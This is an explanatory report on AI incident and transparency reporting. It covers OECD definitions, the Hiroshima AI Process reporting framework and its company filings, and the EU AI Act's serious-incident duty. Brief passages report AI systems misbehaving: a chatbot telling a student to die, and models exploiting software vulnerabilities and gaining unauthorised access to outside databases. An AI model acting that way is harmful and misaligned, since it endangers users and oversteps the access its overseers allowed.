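# AI incident reporting and transparency frameworks: what they require and what they change

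## What AI incident and transparency reporting is

AI incident and transparency reporting is how companies that build or use AI systems, and sometimes the people those systems affect, inform governments and the public about risks and failures. It includes two different kinds of document. A practice report is published and explains how an organisation manages AI risks, including which tests it runs, who can stop a release, and what it shares with outsiders. An incident report describes a single event, and its author sends it to an authority or a database, or makes it public.

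One example of a practice report comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the process's reporting framework. It uses a questionnaire to ask companies, among many other things, how they have built AI risk management into their governance. A company might answer with a page about its safety committee and the points at which that committee can halt a launch.

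In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, an event that *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) draws from the public databases of AI failures. An incident report on it would give the date, the system, the person harmed and perhaps what the company did next. That report alone would not show whether the failure was isolated or part of a pattern, while someone who reads only practice reports learns how companies intend to behave.

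People often confuse incident reporting with transparency reporting, partly because the OECD released a "reporting framework" for each at almost the same time. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the launch of the Hiroshima framework, the one for transparency, to 7 February 2025. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the incident framework and is dated 3 March. The vocabulary overlaps too. The Hiroshima questionnaire has a section on "incident management", and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists incident reporting among the areas that participants cover. Participants describe their procedures for handling incidents there, which they can do without mentioning any actual incident.

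The OECD's incident form has a different purpose. Perset and colleagues list 29 items, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the event, details of the person submitting it, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The names of the AI system and the company behind it are optional. That makes sense because anyone may fill in the form, and a patient or bystander may not know either name.

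Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that writers on AI use "reporting", "sharing" and "disclosure" interchangeably. They suggest using "reporting" only for formal notice from one party to one institution, and "disclosure" for information that one party releases to many. By these definitions, the Hiroshima documents are disclosures, regardless of the scheme's name.

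### Incidents, hazards and near misses

An incident report needs an incident, and there is no agreement on what that is. The OECD's definitions are a common starting point. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drafted them after a survey of more than 30 standards and legal instruments. An AI incident, in their wording, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

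- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same definition as an AI incident, except that the event has not caused one of those harms but "could plausibly lead to" one.

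The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers many kinds of harm, but the harm must have actually occurred. Perset and Aranda count harm to mental health as harm to health, and reputational and financial damage to an organisation as harm to property. "Use" of a system includes deliberate misuse. A system can also cause an incident before its release, for example if its developer infringes copyright by training it on proprietary material.

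A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, along with risks that have not yet produced any event. Wei and Heim consider that category too broad and divide it by how close each thing has come to causing harm. In their scheme, a *hazard* is only a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm. It becomes a *situation* once the system operates in a setting where the harm could occur. The next stages are the *near miss* and the *harm event*, and Wei and Heim call only these two "incidents". They draw the line there because an event leaves traces that a user or bystander may notice, whereas a dormant flaw is found only if somebody looks for it, for example by testing the system.

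Safety specialists care about near misses because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and another estimate that near misses in medicine may occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Nobody has a comparable ratio for AI. Calculating one would require tracking near misses, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for doing so.

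### One wrong dose

Whether an event counts as an AI incident can depend on the definition used, as a hypothetical case shows. A hospital uses an AI tool that reads patients' records and suggests doses. The tool suggests ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner. A nurse finds the number odd, checks it, and gives the correct dose, and the patient never learns of the error.

| Whose definition | What the caught dose counts as |
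|---|---|
| OECD | A hazard, and not an incident |
| AI Incident Database | An incident, because "near harm" is enough |
| AIAAIC, another public database | Doubtful: potential harm is enough, but the event must become public and amount to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
| Wei and Heim | An incident, of the near-miss kind |
| EU AI Act | Not a "serious incident", so no duty to notify anyone |
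| California and New York | Not a "critical safety incident", so no duty to notify anyone |

Now suppose the nurse is busy and the patient gets the drug, bleeds, and recovers overnight. The OECD would now class the event as an incident instead of a hazard. Under the EU Act, the duty to report depends on whether the harm to the patient's health was serious. If the patient dies, the Act clearly requires a report. The California and New York laws would still not cover the event, because the laws' shared definition, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, is limited to matters such as stolen model weights, catastrophic risks and loss of control over the most powerful models.

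Some cases are harder to classify or count. If the nurse catches the error but the patient waits two hours in pain while the ward sorts it out, is that a near miss or a small harm? If the same tool makes the same mistake in forty hospitals, is that one incident or forty? Sidhu and colleagues list both questions as unsolved. Allmendinger and colleagues, following the AI Incident Database, count a whole ongoing episode as one incident, including later lawsuits. That rule is sensible for an editor, but it makes a count of incidents a poor guide to how many people were harmed.

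According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the definitions are meant to give regulators in different countries a shared vocabulary, but each country can decide which incidents and hazards to address.

The label also matters only if somebody records the event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how the OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, which its editors review. A dose that a nurse quietly corrected would not make the news, and it would reach the database only if someone on the ward submitted it. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

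### Seven design choices

Systems for recording events like the wrong dose differ a great deal. Wei and Heim studied nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and pesticides, and reduced the differences to seven choices.

The first is the policy goal, which is usually either learning (finding out why the tool failed to prevent a repeat) or accountability (holding someone responsible for the failure). Few systems achieve both, because people are reluctant to report a mistake to an office that can fine them for it. The second is who reports and who receives the report. Patients can complain to the company, the company can notify a regulator, hospital staff can write to a neutral agency, and anyone can submit to an independent database. Wei and Heim emphasize whether the recipient can punish.

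The designer must also decide which types of event to cover: safety (harm to people, property or the environment), rights (such as discrimination) or security (an outsider exploiting a weakness in the system). Most reporting systems in other industries do not cover both safety and rights, but the EU AI Act does. The designer also chooses how far a risk must have materialised, on the scale from hazard to harm event, before it is reported. A lower threshold provides more to learn from but also more reports to read.

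The fifth choice is whether to make reporting mandatory. Existing mandates mostly cover severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, and near-miss schemes tend to be voluntary. The sixth is whether reporters are identified openly, known only to a few trusted people, or fully anonymous. Full anonymity protects reporters from reprisals, but it prevents investigators from asking them follow-up questions. The last choice is what the recipient does with the report. They may share it with trusted parties, publish it, investigate, or take action against the company.

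The choices are related. A system for learning tends to be voluntary and confidential, accept reports of near misses, and be run by an agency that cannot punish, while a system for accountability tends to require named companies to report actual harm to a regulator that can. Two people who call for "AI incident reporting" may want nearly opposite things without noticing, because proposals often leave the choices out. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles on the subject from their literature search of 2023 and 2024. Only three addressed all seven choices, 21 did not address anonymity, and 18 left open whether reporting would be compulsory.

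### Where the idea came from

Incident reporting began in other fields. American aviation has had a confidential channel for reporting close calls and mistakes since 1975, and in medicine the law requires hospitals and device makers to report severe harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites two more precedents for near misses: international aviation rules that require investigation without blame, and the Basel II banking rules, which feed near-miss data into risk management. Private groups then built public databases of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and the OECD added its monitor in 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 9,001 incidents going back to 2016 in these three databases as of September 2026. Also in 2023, the G7 opened its Hiroshima process, which began separate work on publishing practices. China issued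 a regulation in August 2023 requiring providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. In July 2025, Wei and Heim named China and the EU as the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since adopted mandates too.

### Four views of how reporting should work

Supporters of voluntary publication want companies to describe their practices in a common format. The OECD argues that this builds a shared understanding of how organisations handle risk and lets companies show their approach. Voluntary publication also doesn't require companies to admit failures, which makes it easier for them to take part but also easier for readers to discount what they publish.

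Supporters of a legal duty to report serious AI incidents point out that companies have reason to keep some incidents quiet. They would require companies to notify an authority, but keep the duty narrow so that companies know what to report and officials can read the reports they receive.

Supporters of wide collection think a narrow reporting duty misses most of what could be learned. They would collect reports of near misses as well as harms, and from users, staff and researchers as well as companies. Sidhu and colleagues cite a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that goes further, making it compulsory to report all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity. The objection is the burden on the people who must write and review the reports.

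The remaining view is that reporting may do little on its own. Sidhu and colleagues, who favour better reporting, accept that collecting information does not reduce risk unless someone analyses it and acts on it. Wei and Heim allow that other kinds of oversight might serve learning or accountability better, and they did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits. Sceptics go further, asking who checks whether a report is true and what happens to a company that files a bad one.

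## The case for voluntary public reporting: the Hiroshima AI Process framework

The Hiroshima framework, the main working example of voluntary publication, began as a list of promises. In October 2023, five months after the summit that started the process, the G7 leaders agreed on a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), summarises the actions. Developers should identify risks, watch for vulnerabilities after release, report publicly, share information, set up governance and risk management, and keep their systems secure. They should also label AI-made content so that people can trace its origin, do safety research, apply AI to global problems, help write technical standards, and safeguard the data they use.

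The code is voluntary, and it came with no way to tell who followed it. In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD to find one. Seventeen organisations, including Google, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI, helped shape the draft reporting framework (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2025). The OECD then piloted the draft with 20 organisations from ten countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The participants were a mix of AI developers, large technology companies, start-ups, universities and AI auditing firms (Italian G7 presidency, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024).

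The questionnaire that opened in February 2025 had 39 questions under seven headings:

- risk identification and evaluation;
- risk management and information security;
- transparency reporting on advanced AI systems;
- organisational governance, incident management and transparency;
- content authentication and provenance, meaning ways to show that AI made something;
- research and investment in AI safety;
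- advancing human and global interests.

The headings in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* do not match the code's 11 actions one to one, and the first heading covers four of them. Companies answer questions about incidents under three headings. They say under the first whether they use incident reports to spot risks, under the second how they deal with incidents, and under the fourth how they document incidents and whom they tell.

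### Who files, and what the OECD checks

Any organisation that develops, deploys or supplies advanced AI may file a report, and the OECD defines advanced AI loosely. The first-year reporters ranged from OpenAI to Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. However, a reporting organisation had to come from an OECD member state, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group now joined to the OECD), or another country that follows the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that this excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Their study, for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is the fullest outside review of the first year.

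The company writes its own answers, and the OECD publishes them in full under the company's name. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes the first version's rules. A company had to attest that its information was true to the best of its knowledge, answer every question, and file again at least once a year. OECD staff checked that the company came from an eligible country, that it had answered all the questions, and that its links worked, but they did not assess the answers.

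The OECD could ask for supporting information, which would stay private. It could also remove an organisation from its list for missing the yearly report, giving information that it did not believe to be true, or acting against what it had reported. But the rules did not assign anyone to look for such cases.

The OECD now states more bluntly on the site that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them, and that listing an organisation does not mean endorsing it or certifying that it follows the code. It also tells organisations to leave out anything confidential or sensitive. That is reasonable for a public document, but it gives a company still investigating a security breach a reason not to mention it.

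### The first 25 reports

The OECD had published 19 reports by the end of April 2025 and 25 by the end of the year. Bogen and colleagues looked at the first 24, of which nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the organisations had 250 or more employees, and three had fewer than ten.

The OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, appeared in September 2025. The OECD's summary of it, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists ten findings. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks for society as a whole and used more advanced methods to evaluate them. Developers of the most capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly informed their clients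 through contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few outside the large firms used technical marks such as watermarks.

The OECD found that companies had combined dedicated teams and board oversight with incident response plans, and it saw "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures". *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's earlier summary of the first 19 reports, adds that several companies published updates on incidents or joined schemes for sharing information about threats. These findings are encouraging but hard to weigh, because the OECD does not name an incident or count the companies that had a response plan in either summary. "Greater" also implies a comparison with an earlier time, but in 2025 there was no earlier round of reports.

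Bogen and colleagues were less satisfied with the same material, finding the answers mostly "high-level and difficult to verify". Reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed that with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models, so two reports might not be directly comparable. Few organisations gave numbers, such as error rates, that would show whether a practice worked, and most did not distinguish current practices from planned ones.

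The questions were partly at fault. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer with a yes and a sentence about its policy. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave short, uniform answers that sent the reader to their own websites, even though they had the staff to answer in detail. Brookings takes donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and its review is favorable to the framework overall, so these criticisms don't come from opponents of the framework.

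### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after testing it with organisations from seven countries. The biggest change is that it now distinguishes model developers, who build the underlying model, from application developers, who build products with AI, and deployers, who use AI (OECD, 2026). Under the old version, companies that only used AI still faced questions about how they chose training data. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, had marked several sections "not applicable" for similar reasons.

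Several questions now pair tick boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each one carries it out. The new version also has questions about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence.

Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, all with a publication date of 2 October. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (23 November) began a series of posts about them. The next post, *Governing agentic AI* (1 December), reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, from a few internal research tools to features in thousands of product releases. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they include agents in risk management across a system's lifecycle.

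Only eight of the 26 described assessing the whole system, including the tools the model can use, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to and the setting in which it works. An agent that can look up a customer's order may run on the same model as one that can also issue refunds, so testing the model alone would not distinguish them. One of the eight was a firm with fewer than ten employees, so size doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

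These numbers are based on what organisations wrote about themselves. Some of the other 18 may assess whole systems and not have mentioned it, and some of the eight may do so less thoroughly than they suggest. Still, the OECD could hardly have produced a count like this from the first version, which let each company decide whether to mention agents. A customer who reads the count now knows to ask a supplier whether it assesses whole systems.

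### One company's answers on incidents

The AI developer Anthropic filed its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) in April 2025. It contains these answers on incidents, which show more clearly what the framework gives a reader. The Transparency Hub they mention is part of the company's own website.

| What the questionnaire asks | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Does the company use incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks? | Yes |
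| How does it address vulnerabilities, incidents and emerging risks? | See "Post-Deployment Monitoring" in the Transparency Hub |
| Does it keep an internal record of the steps it takes on reported incidents, and how? | See the same section |
| How does it share information about incidents and misuse with others? | See "Information Sharing on Risks and Threats" in the Hub |
| Does it share information about incidents with others concerned, and does it report publicly? | See the same section; Anthropic is also a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum and has signed its agreement on sharing information |

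In its report, Anthropic says it uses incident reports, monitors its models after release, and has agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The last item is the most useful because it is a specific commitment with named partners, and Anthropic included it in the report itself.

The report leaves out most of what someone worried about incidents would want to know. It does not define an incident, give the number of incidents, identify who decides that an event is serious, or indicate how quickly the company acts. Anthropic does not say whether it has ever passed on information under the agreement. It answers the yes-or-no question about public reporting with a reference to another page.

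Anthropic's report has a fixed date, but the company can change the web pages the report links to at any time. Anyone who follows the 2025 links at the end of 2026 will see the current pages and can't easily tell what they said when Anthropic filed the report. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page labels the company's practices with the pledges they serve, including the Hiroshima code. Using one text for several purposes is efficient and is one of the things supporters like about the framework, but it leaves very little in the Hiroshima report itself.

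Other companies wrote more. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives the same bare "yes" to the question about using incident reports, but it also names the channels through which outsiders can report problems: a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities, a form for reporting unexpected model behaviour, and a programme that pays people who find security flaws. This is practical information for anyone with a problem to report. The section also gives figures for the testing OpenAI did before releasing GPT-4o, which involved more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages, but it doesn't give any for the reports that came in through these channels.

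This is largely because the questionnaire covers procedures rather than events. By contrast, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give authorities the timeline, harm and root cause of a serious incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Anthropic has since filed a second Hiroshima report, under version 2.0.

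### What supporters say for it

Supporters' first argument is that the framework makes companies easier to compare. Before there was a common questionnaire, anyone comparing how a Japanese telecoms company and an American AI laboratory handled risk had to search two sets of documents, each written in the company's own way. The OECD says the framework provides "common reference points". In an OECD press release (2025), Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, argued that these can spread good practice and encourage AI adoption, including in smaller firms.

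Public reports also let companies learn from one another. A company setting up its first AI risk committee can read, for free and without asking a competitor, how more than 40 other organisations have described theirs. Some participants say they learned as much from writing a report as from reading one. They told the OECD that the work had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presents this as a main benefit and describes the scheme as a tool for building capacity inside companies as well as for transparency. People from 11 of the first 19 participants said much the same in interviews with Ema and colleagues.

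Most of the people who gave those accounts had written the reports themselves, their companies had chosen to take part, and eight of the 19 organisations gave no interview. Other evidence is needed to determine whether any company went on to manage risk differently.

Supporters also regard the framework as less burdensome than a legal duty. The burden was light for some companies. Ema and colleagues found that some interviewees had mainly reorganised information they had already published, but others had to collect new information, and several Japanese companies had trouble explaining the exercise to their own departments. Bogen and colleagues found that small firms struggle most, because they may have no staff to spare for the work and often know little about the models they buy from others. The OECD designed version 2.0 largely with small firms in mind.

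A voluntary scheme can also change quickly. In February 2026 the OECD, Japan's ministry, Microsoft and the Indian IT company Infosys held a session on the framework in New Delhi. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page, participants discussed how voluntary frameworks can complement national policies by "enabling faster learning cycles". The OECD's revision of its own questionnaire supports this point, since it published a new version, with questions on agents, less than 16 months after the first. The French business publication Alliancy instead saw the revision as a sign that the framework was rushing to catch up with the technology.

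Companies that operate in many countries tend to stress a different benefit, which is less duplicated reporting. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce argues that the main obstacles to responsible AI include fragmented regulation as well as technical difficulty. Countries define risk and transparency differently, so a company that sells in many of them has to describe the same practices repeatedly. Amanda Craig of Microsoft hopes the framework can streamline reporting and help align companies on what regulators and others will expect of them. Both companies would save money if this worked, but less duplicated paperwork would also free up time for the people who manage the risks.

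### One report for several regimes

The EU's rules provide the best test so far of whether one set of documents can serve several purposes. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the framework line by line with the EU AI Act and its code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reports that about 80% of the Hiroshima questions refer to matters that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those show strong or partial alignment.

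Multiplying the two figures shows that about 46% of the whole questionnaire matches EU requirements at least partly, although "partial" could include some loose matches. Ségerie and Salter say the saving comes mainly when a company reuses evidence it has already gathered for the EU to answer the Hiroshima questionnaire.

Work done for a Hiroshima report is less easily reused for EU compliance. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework, so a company that files a good report still has all the same EU obligations. For a company subject to EU law, the Hiroshima report takes little extra work and makes some of its practices public. A company outside the EU's reach has no EU compliance file to draw on and needs some other reason to do the work.

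### Comparison without ranking

Comparable reports can be ranked, but when Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some objected strongly. The OECD records the same view among participants, that a ranking might penalise honesty and put companies off. For example, a simple score could easily favour a company that covers a gap in its testing with a vague paragraph over one that admits the gap. Since nobody checks the answers, a ranking would partly measure how well companies write.

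This is a good argument against crude scores, but it also weakens the case for the framework. Bogen and colleagues observe that if outsiders can't tell strong practice from weak, reporting does little for the reputation of a company with strong practice. Companies with weaker practice also have reason to resist any change that would expose them. In the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema and colleagues propose giving companies credit for choosing to be open and judging the content of each report case by case. That would protect honest reporters, but customers comparing two suppliers would still have to work out for themselves which is safer.

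### Pledges and reports

The most common objection is that too few organisations take part. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* ("Hiroshima AI is still looking for speakers to become a world standard") called the first year's result modest and described 25 reports as a starting point for a project backed by the G7. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped draft the framework had filed a report. Two of the 17, Meta and Mistral AI, had still not done so at the end of November 2026.

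The OECD responded with version 2.0. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, told the launch event that the changes would encourage small firms with few resources to take part. The OECD's launch press release announced that more than 50 companies had already pledged to complete a report. The OECD has published their names, so anyone can compare them with the reports on its site.

| Stage | Number |
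|---|---|
| Organisations in the 2024 pilot | 20 |
| Reports published in 2025 | 25 |
| Organisations that had pledged a version 2.0 report by May 2026 | More than 50 |
| Reports published in 2026, to the end of November | 35 |
| Pledging organisations among those 35 | About 20 |

So after six months, fewer than two in five of the organisations that pledged had filed a report. Those yet to file included Amazon, SoftBank, Capgemini, Mistral AI and the German online retailer Zalando, whose head for Western Europe had told the launch event that transparency was the only way to keep customers' trust. None has broken a rule, since the scheme has no penalties and accepts reports at any time. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analysis, and has since set 15 January 2027 as the date for its forthcoming report, so the number of filings may well rise.

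Thirty-five organisations filed reports in 2026, ten more than the year before, and 19 of them were filing for the first time. But nine of the 25 first-year reporters, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed again, although the OECD asks for an update every year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years.

Organisations seem to file where their own government promotes the scheme, which may explain some of the growth. No French organisation filed in 2025, but nine of the 31 reports that the OECD published in October 2026 came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Japan, which started the process, had supplied the most reports in the first year. Two rounds are limited evidence, but if the pattern is real, the 66 countries and regions that had joined the scheme's support group by March 2026 could do more for uptake than another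 revision of the questions.

### Little known and unchecked

Few people know much about the framework. Ema and colleagues' interviewees said its significance was poorly understood, both outside and within their own companies. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people who work in or around AI, and about half knew of the framework but not in any detail. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample probably overstates awareness among the wider public.

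In response, supporters have proposed ways to make the reports more visible and easier to use. The OECD has suggested a logo for participants and closer contact with investors, and one person interviewed by Ema and colleagues thought shareholder interest would be a strong incentive. In December 2025, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. The OECD's site now lets readers search them by keyword, country and period. Bogen and colleagues had also wanted filters for company size and type, which would help small firms find others like them.

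The lack of checking is a harder objection to answer because it is part of the design. The OECD says that it does not verify reports and that companies alone are responsible for what they submit. Participants described their reports to the OECD as good-faith contributions. One practical defence is that a company expecting an inspection might write less or not file at all, and a scheme that depends on goodwill can't lose many members and still work. Ema and colleagues accept that the truth of the reports matters, but they suggest that audits might work better through a separate mechanism.

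Bogen and colleagues propose a less demanding step, in which companies would state which parts of a report an outsider had audited, who did the audit, when, and what they found. The OECD would not have to inspect anyone, and readers could tell checked claims from unchecked ones. Each company would still decide whether to hire an auditor, and the case for mandatory outside checks rests on other arguments.

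Some of the framework's supporters doubt that a voluntary scheme can be enough. In June 2025 CAIDP, a member of the framework's partner community, called the first reports "a meaningful step toward greater public accountability". In the same statement, it told the G7 that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and urged G7 leaders to write the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

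## The case for a legal duty to report serious incidents

Others besides CAIDP want binding rules. Supporters of a legal duty to report serious incidents argue that companies will not disclose the worst ones voluntarily and that outsiders can rarely discover them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts its argument from the point that even a well-designed safety policy will not prevent every serious failure. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. Some harms appear only once many people use a model, and developers are well placed to see them through complaints, logs and monitoring. Governments see much less, and developers publish very little. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose,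 gave them an average of 15% for information about the effects of their models after release, the lowest of any area.

Bommasani and colleagues think a reporting system could narrow this gap at a modest cost. A regulator can define a reportable event by its result, such as a death or a large loss, without guessing every cause in advance. Companies have to report only when something goes wrong, and the regulator can ask for more detail about worse events. If several reports describe the same weakness, other developers can look for it in their own models.

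The argument has since become more urgent. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Detailed rules written now might lock in policies that do not work, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. A duty to report addresses this dilemma by producing the evidence that later rules would need.

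The Carnegie study takes its title from a phrase in the California report. "Trust" means that companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. "Verify" means that public bodies can check what the companies claim. This is less demanding than a licence, since a company does not need permission to release a model, but more demanding than the Hiroshima framework, under which the OECD publishes what companies send without checking it. Some of the study's contributors are close to the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California report, has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at Cal OES, the California agency that receives incident reports.

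Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that mandatory reporting often disappoints, citing evidence that few people comply with schemes such as those for adverse reactions to vaccines. They conclude that reporting works better when the reporter and the regulator both want the problem solved, or when the law gives reporters some protection. An AI company probably wants help if foreign hackers steal its model, but it may be less willing to file a report that could help a dead user's family sue it.

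This is awkward for supporters of a duty, because they want it mainly for cases in which a company would rather keep quiet. They answer that with a duty in place, a company that hides a reportable event breaks the law, and an employee who knows about it can point to the rule. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want legal protection for whistleblowers and a voluntary reporting channel for users alongside the mandatory one for developers.

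### The European duty for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents, one for makers of "high-risk" AI systems and one for makers of the most capable underlying models. One group of high-risk systems has sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The other consists of AI that is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift or toy, or is such a product itself.

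A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters because AI systems often harm people through somebody else's decision, as when a biased score leads a recruiter to reject an applicant. Without that word, a provider could argue that the recruiter caused the harm.

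Article 73 of the Act requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also sets deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, in some cases, the organisation using the system learns of the incident. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach that harms people in several member states. It is ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents.

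A provider gets more time to report a death than a power failure, possibly because the shorter deadline is for harm that may still be spreading, which an authority could limit if it knew quickly. A provider that does not yet understand what happened can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so an unfinished investigation is no excuse for missing the deadline.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and it must also notify the European Commission.

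The Act is meant to spare companies that already report accidents under other laws from reporting them twice. For AI in medical devices, it limits the reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights. If the hospital's dosing tool counted as a medical device and killed a patient, the death would fit the Act's definition of a serious incident, but the manufacturer would report it under the EU's medical device rules instead.

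The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives two main purposes for the duty to report serious incidents, which are to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns and to make providers clearly accountable. Wei and Heim found these goals, learning and accountability, hard to combine in one system. The accompanying draft form, the Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has separate fields for when the incident happened, when somebody detected it and when the manufacturer realised that it had to report. An official can compare those dates with the deadline and see how long the manufacturer took at each step.

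### When the high-risk duty starts

The high-risk duty was due to apply from August 2026, but its starting date is now uncertain. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise them. In July 2026 the EU therefore postponed much of the high-risk regime through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

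The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for most of the regulated products. If that is right, the Omnibus, which was meant to give companies more time, brought the duty forward by a year for those products, because the original Act had delayed all their obligations until August 2027. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates of December 2027 and August 2028 for the reporting duty as well.

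The central bank's reading fits the amended Act better in practice. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The Omnibus also moved the date in a transitional rule, so a system on the market before the high-risk requirements begin will come under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterward. A company that sells a hiring tool in December 2026 is therefore unlikely to have duties under Article 73 for another year, and perhaps longer if it does not change the tool. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

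Once the duty applies, most providers will report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Under the Omnibus, companies that build a product on their own general-purpose model will instead report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, as will providers of AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office will pass the information to the authority in the provider's home country. A company that sells a hiring tool based on its own chatbot model would deal with the AI Office, while a start-up that rents the same model for a rival tool would deal with national authorities. Exceptions apply to several fields, including critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

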